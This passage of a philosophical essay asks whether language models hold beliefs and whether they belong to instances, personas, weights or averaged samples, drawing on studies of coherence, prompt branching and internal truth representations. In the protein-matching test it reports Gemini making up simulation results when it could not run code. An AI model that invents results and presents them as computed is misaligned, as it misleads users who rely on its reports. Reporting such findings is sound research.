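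The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little for a mind to persist. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored numbers connect the steps far more richly. Their reply is only partly convincing, because with the weights fixed, the transcript determines almost everything that an instance stores. As they explain, when a conversation moves to another server, the provider usually recomputes the stored numbers from the transcript and gets nearly identical ones. But the rabbit example shows that an instance can be in a state that nobody could identify from the transcript alone, and a belief might be such a state.

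### A superposition of characters

In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe a model as maintaining a *superposition* of many possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with a guessing game in which the model says it has thought of an object and the user asks questions about it. A person would choose an object at the start, but the model may not have, so if the user gives up and asks for the answer, it generates an object that fits its earlier replies. Rerunning that last step may produce a different object that also fits.

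On this view, separate samples show the range of characters that a prompt leaves open, and their average need not match any one character's opinion. The view also implies that answers should agree more within a conversation than between conversations. Suppose a prompt leaves a 0.7 probability that the character is an optimist, who says "yes" 90% of the time, and a 0.3 probability that it is a pessimist, who says "yes" 10% of the time. Separate samples then give "yes" 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66% of the time. But once the model has said "yes", the probability that the character is the optimist rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. If the user then asks an equivalent question in the same conversation, the model says "yes" about 86% of the time.

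Beckmann and Butlin argue that some characters are more stable than this picture suggests. They cite a 2026 study by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models answer questions as 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions captured 70% of the differences between characters, although the full activity has thousands of dimensions. Qwen 3 32B needed 8 dimensions and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19. The most important dimension ran from roles close to the usual helpful assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to ghosts and demons. A small number of dimensions doesn't prove that there are separate personas, since characters could still blend into one another. Beckmann and Butlin find the best evidence for a stable persona in the assistant, because a user must apply sustained pressure to move a model away from it.

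If personas hold beliefs, there are two ways to count the minds involved. Each stretch of a conversation in which a single persona is active could be a separate mind, or the mind could be whatever in the weights produces that persona in every conversation where it appears. In the second case, an average over separate samples could describe the holder of the belief, provided every sample expressed the same persona. Researchers would have to check this, because some fine-tuned models give several incompatible identities in answer to the same prompt.

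Whether a model has contradicted itself also depends on whether we attribute beliefs to the instance or to the persona. If a conversation pushes a model from one persona to another and its answers change, the instance has contradicted itself, but neither persona has. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed drastically after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually regard him as the same person before and after, partly because he kept his memories. A new persona likewise has access to everything the instance stored before the change, which they count as a reason to attribute beliefs to the instance.

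### Branching from the same reasoning

Smolin and Wilder measured how much instances with the same weights can differ. They used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, a model wrote five independent pieces of reasoning, or *prefixes*, about how likely the unknown was, without being asked for a number. The model then continued from each prefix five times and was asked for a probability each time. This produced 750 probabilities (30 × 5 × 5) per model and domain.

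The prefix typically explained about half the variation among answers about a case. It would explain exactly half if the prefix averages had a standard deviation of 0.10 around the overall average, and the answers had a standard deviation of 0.10 around their own prefix's average. With those figures, the accuracy of an average of 25 answers depends heavily on how many prefixes those answers come from.

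| Source of the 25 answers | Typical error as an estimate of the overall average |
|---|---|
| 25 prefixes, one answer each | 0.028 |
| 5 prefixes, five answers each | 0.049 |
| 1 prefix, 25 answers | 0.102 |

Researchers who want to describe the weights should therefore use as many prefixes as possible. The 25 answers from one prefix estimate the overall average poorly, but they estimate that prefix's own average to within about 0.02. Averaging over 1,000 prefixes would give the overall average almost exactly, but a typical prefix's average would still differ from it by 0.10. If each instance has reached its own conclusion by reasoning, averaging over prefixes means treating their differences of opinion as noise.

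The other half of the variation may not be noise either. The probability prompt required the model to reason again before giving a number, so its opinion could have changed further after the shared prefix.

The prefixes affected decisions as well as stated numbers. Smolin and Wilder generated 20 prefixes per case and asked all 16 of their questions after each one, to compare predictions within and between prefixes. Reports and decisions predicted each other best when they shared a prefix, but answers that followed a different prefix still had some predictive value, so instances with the same weights also have a good deal in common. The comparison covered only these two models, and neither was the strongest in the study.

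### Coherence within one conversation

An instance's text may also include its own earlier answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Linus Filbry and colleagues report that this makes a large difference to coherence. They used questions about future events to test the rule for an event and its negation, along with two others: an event can't be more likely than another event that it guarantees, and two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. They wrote ten sets of questions for each rule and put them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B, either in separate conversations or one after another in a single conversation.

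In separate conversations, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets. For example, Gemini gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election, and a non-Democrat a 55% chance. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass by the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. Within one conversation, Gemini broke a rule in only 10% of the sets, and Gemma in one set out of 30.

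Sampling noise alone could produce high failure rates, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and counted even the smallest deviation as a failure. A model that was equally likely to answer 65%, 70% or 75% about an event, and 25%, 30% or 35% about its negation, would fail the test two thirds of the time, even though its average answers, 70% and 30%, would be coherent.

The low failure rates also have two possible explanations. The model may have a settled view of the election that guides both answers. Or it may read that it has just given 35% and subtract that from 100%, even if it would have begun with 10% or 60% in another conversation. Filbry and colleagues favour something like the second explanation, suggesting that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations.

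In other tests in the study, models produced coherent probabilities by calculating them. The researchers invented a set of proteins, gave the models every probability they needed, and asked which protein matched some experimental results. In one case, the correct probability for the leading protein was 96.7%. Gemma gave it 64.3% without reasoning and 96.7% after working through Bayes's rule. A harder version required a computer simulation. When Gemini couldn't run code, it made up simulation results and gave 84.7% to a protein whose correct probability was 26.1%. When it could run code, it gave 26.6%. Only the instance that did the calculation had the correct answer, and another instance would have to calculate it again.

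Researchers could test whether an instance holds a probability or only reads it from the transcript by having one model answer the first question and a different model answer the second in the same conversation. If these mixed pairs were as coherent as pairs from a single model, the transcript alone would be enough to explain the coherence. Beckmann and Butlin did nearly the reverse. They kept the transcript the same and changed what the instance had stored. In a conversation that had led Qwen 3 32B to describe itself as a conscious being, they shifted the stored numbers from the model's own turns towards the assistant persona. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited one always called itself a language model. The answer therefore depended on more than the words in the transcript. This was a preliminary test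 of one model's identity, and probabilities might behave differently.

An instance of the model may still have beliefs even if it relies on reading its earlier answers. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has lost much of his memory and looks up a museum's address in a notebook. They argue that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks, because he relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory. An instance could hold beliefs in its transcript in the same way. But those beliefs would end with the conversation, and an average over separate conversations wouldn't measure them.

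### Belief as what predicts behaviour

According to *interpretationism*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use this view to attribute beliefs and desires to instances of a language model. They expect an instance to be helpful, honest and harmless, and to pursue whatever goals the prompt sets.

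For an interpretationist, an orderly average matters only if it helps predict what a system will do next. In the bridge example, attributing a belief of 0.7 to the split system predicts that it will refuse to pay 80 cents for a dollar ticket, but 70% of its runs buy one. Attributing a belief to each run works much better, since only the runs that answered 1.0 will buy. Smolin and Wilder's main test of a single inferred belief provides the kind of evidence that interpretationists want. Their branching results suggest attributing some beliefs to the weights and others to particular instances, because answers from a different prefix were useful, but answers from the same prefix were more useful.

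The usual objection is that this counts too many things as having beliefs. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes a passage in which Chalmers raises it. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map behaves as if it believes that the apartment has a certain shape and wants to cross it. Chalmers therefore uses the term *quasi-belief* for whatever meets the interpretationist's definition, and leaves open whether it is real belief. An interpretationist can reply that some belief attributions predict more than others. The vacuum cleaner's supposed beliefs predict little beyond its route, while one number per patient helped to predict 13 different decisions by a language model.

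Congdon also objects that a single instruction to play a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs, so they reflect the context more than a mind. Goldstein and Lederman could answer that the instruction creates a different instance with different beliefs. But an instance that answers only one question can't contradict itself. If we divide a model into more belief holders, coherence becomes easier to achieve and each belief predicts less. A belief is worth attributing only if it covers several different answers.

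### Belief as an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for belief inside the model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four standards that an internal state can meet to varying degrees. *Accuracy* means that the state is usually right about settled facts that the model should know. *Coherence* means that it obeys logic or the rules of probability and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence. *Uniformity* means that it works the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. *Use* means that the model uses it as a belief to produce its output.

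Accuracy and coherence are not enough on their own to show that a model has beliefs. Earlier researchers had trained probes to recognise true statements from a model's internal activity. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had therefore found something other than truth. Requiring coherence as well doesn't solve this, because other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, can be almost as coherent as truth. There is also some evidence that models don't represent truth uniformly, since Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models represented it differently in positive and negative statements about cities.

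To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the model's output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers altered its internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registered as false, and the model then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it used the state as a belief.

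On this account, even a perfectly coherent average over many runs is only indirect evidence of a belief, because the state that counts as the belief must have its effects within a single run. Chlon and colleagues copied a count of symbols from one run to another and found that this changed the model's predictions, which is closer to the evidence the account requires.

Hofweber and colleagues add that a state can carry information without being a belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals, but the snow has no beliefs about them. In their view, a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict text badly. Later training that rewards truthful answers could turn such states into beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein are less worried about the aim of training, because evolution selected humans for reproduction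 and humans came to track the truth as a by-product. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, training a model to be an assistant may be what makes belief possible. But Jang and colleagues found that this training also makes sample frequencies a worse guide to probabilities, which is a problem for anyone who reads beliefs from those frequencies.

A model's internal state may represent what a character takes to be true. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lampinen and colleagues in which the internal signal that separated true claims from false ones changed with the persona. Finding such a signal therefore doesn't settle whether the belief belongs to the weights or the persona. A defender of the search for internal states can reply that most role play changes them less than this. Sturgeon and colleagues found that when models played historical figures convincingly, their internal representations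 of truth stayed largely the same. In those cases, the internal state could help distinguish what a model represents as true from what it says in character, a difference that its answers alone would not reveal.

### The samples as a group

One could also treat the samples as a group. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation such as a company or a court can hold a view that none of its members holds. Similarly, an average of 0.7 could be the group's view even if every sample is 0 or 1.

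The groups that List and Pettit describe have procedures for reaching a joint view, and they act on it. Samples from separate calls don't form such a group, because they never interact and none of them acts on the average, which exists only in the researcher's calculations. Similarly, if 30 strangers guess the weight of an ox, the average of their guesses isn't a belief they hold.

However, someone could build a system that acts on the average. A program that averaged 100 of the split system's runs before deciding whether to buy the 80-cent ticket would turn it down about 99% of the time, as someone with a steady belief of 0.7 should. The belief would then belong to the whole program, including the averaging step.

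The program would also need a way to keep its views on related questions consistent, since neither majority votes nor averages guarantee this. The designer might have it average some probabilities and calculate the rest from them, much as a court facing the discursive dilemma can vote only on the premises and derive the verdict from them. Much of the program's coherence would then come from that rule, and a user who asks the model directly and receives a single sample would not get that coherence.
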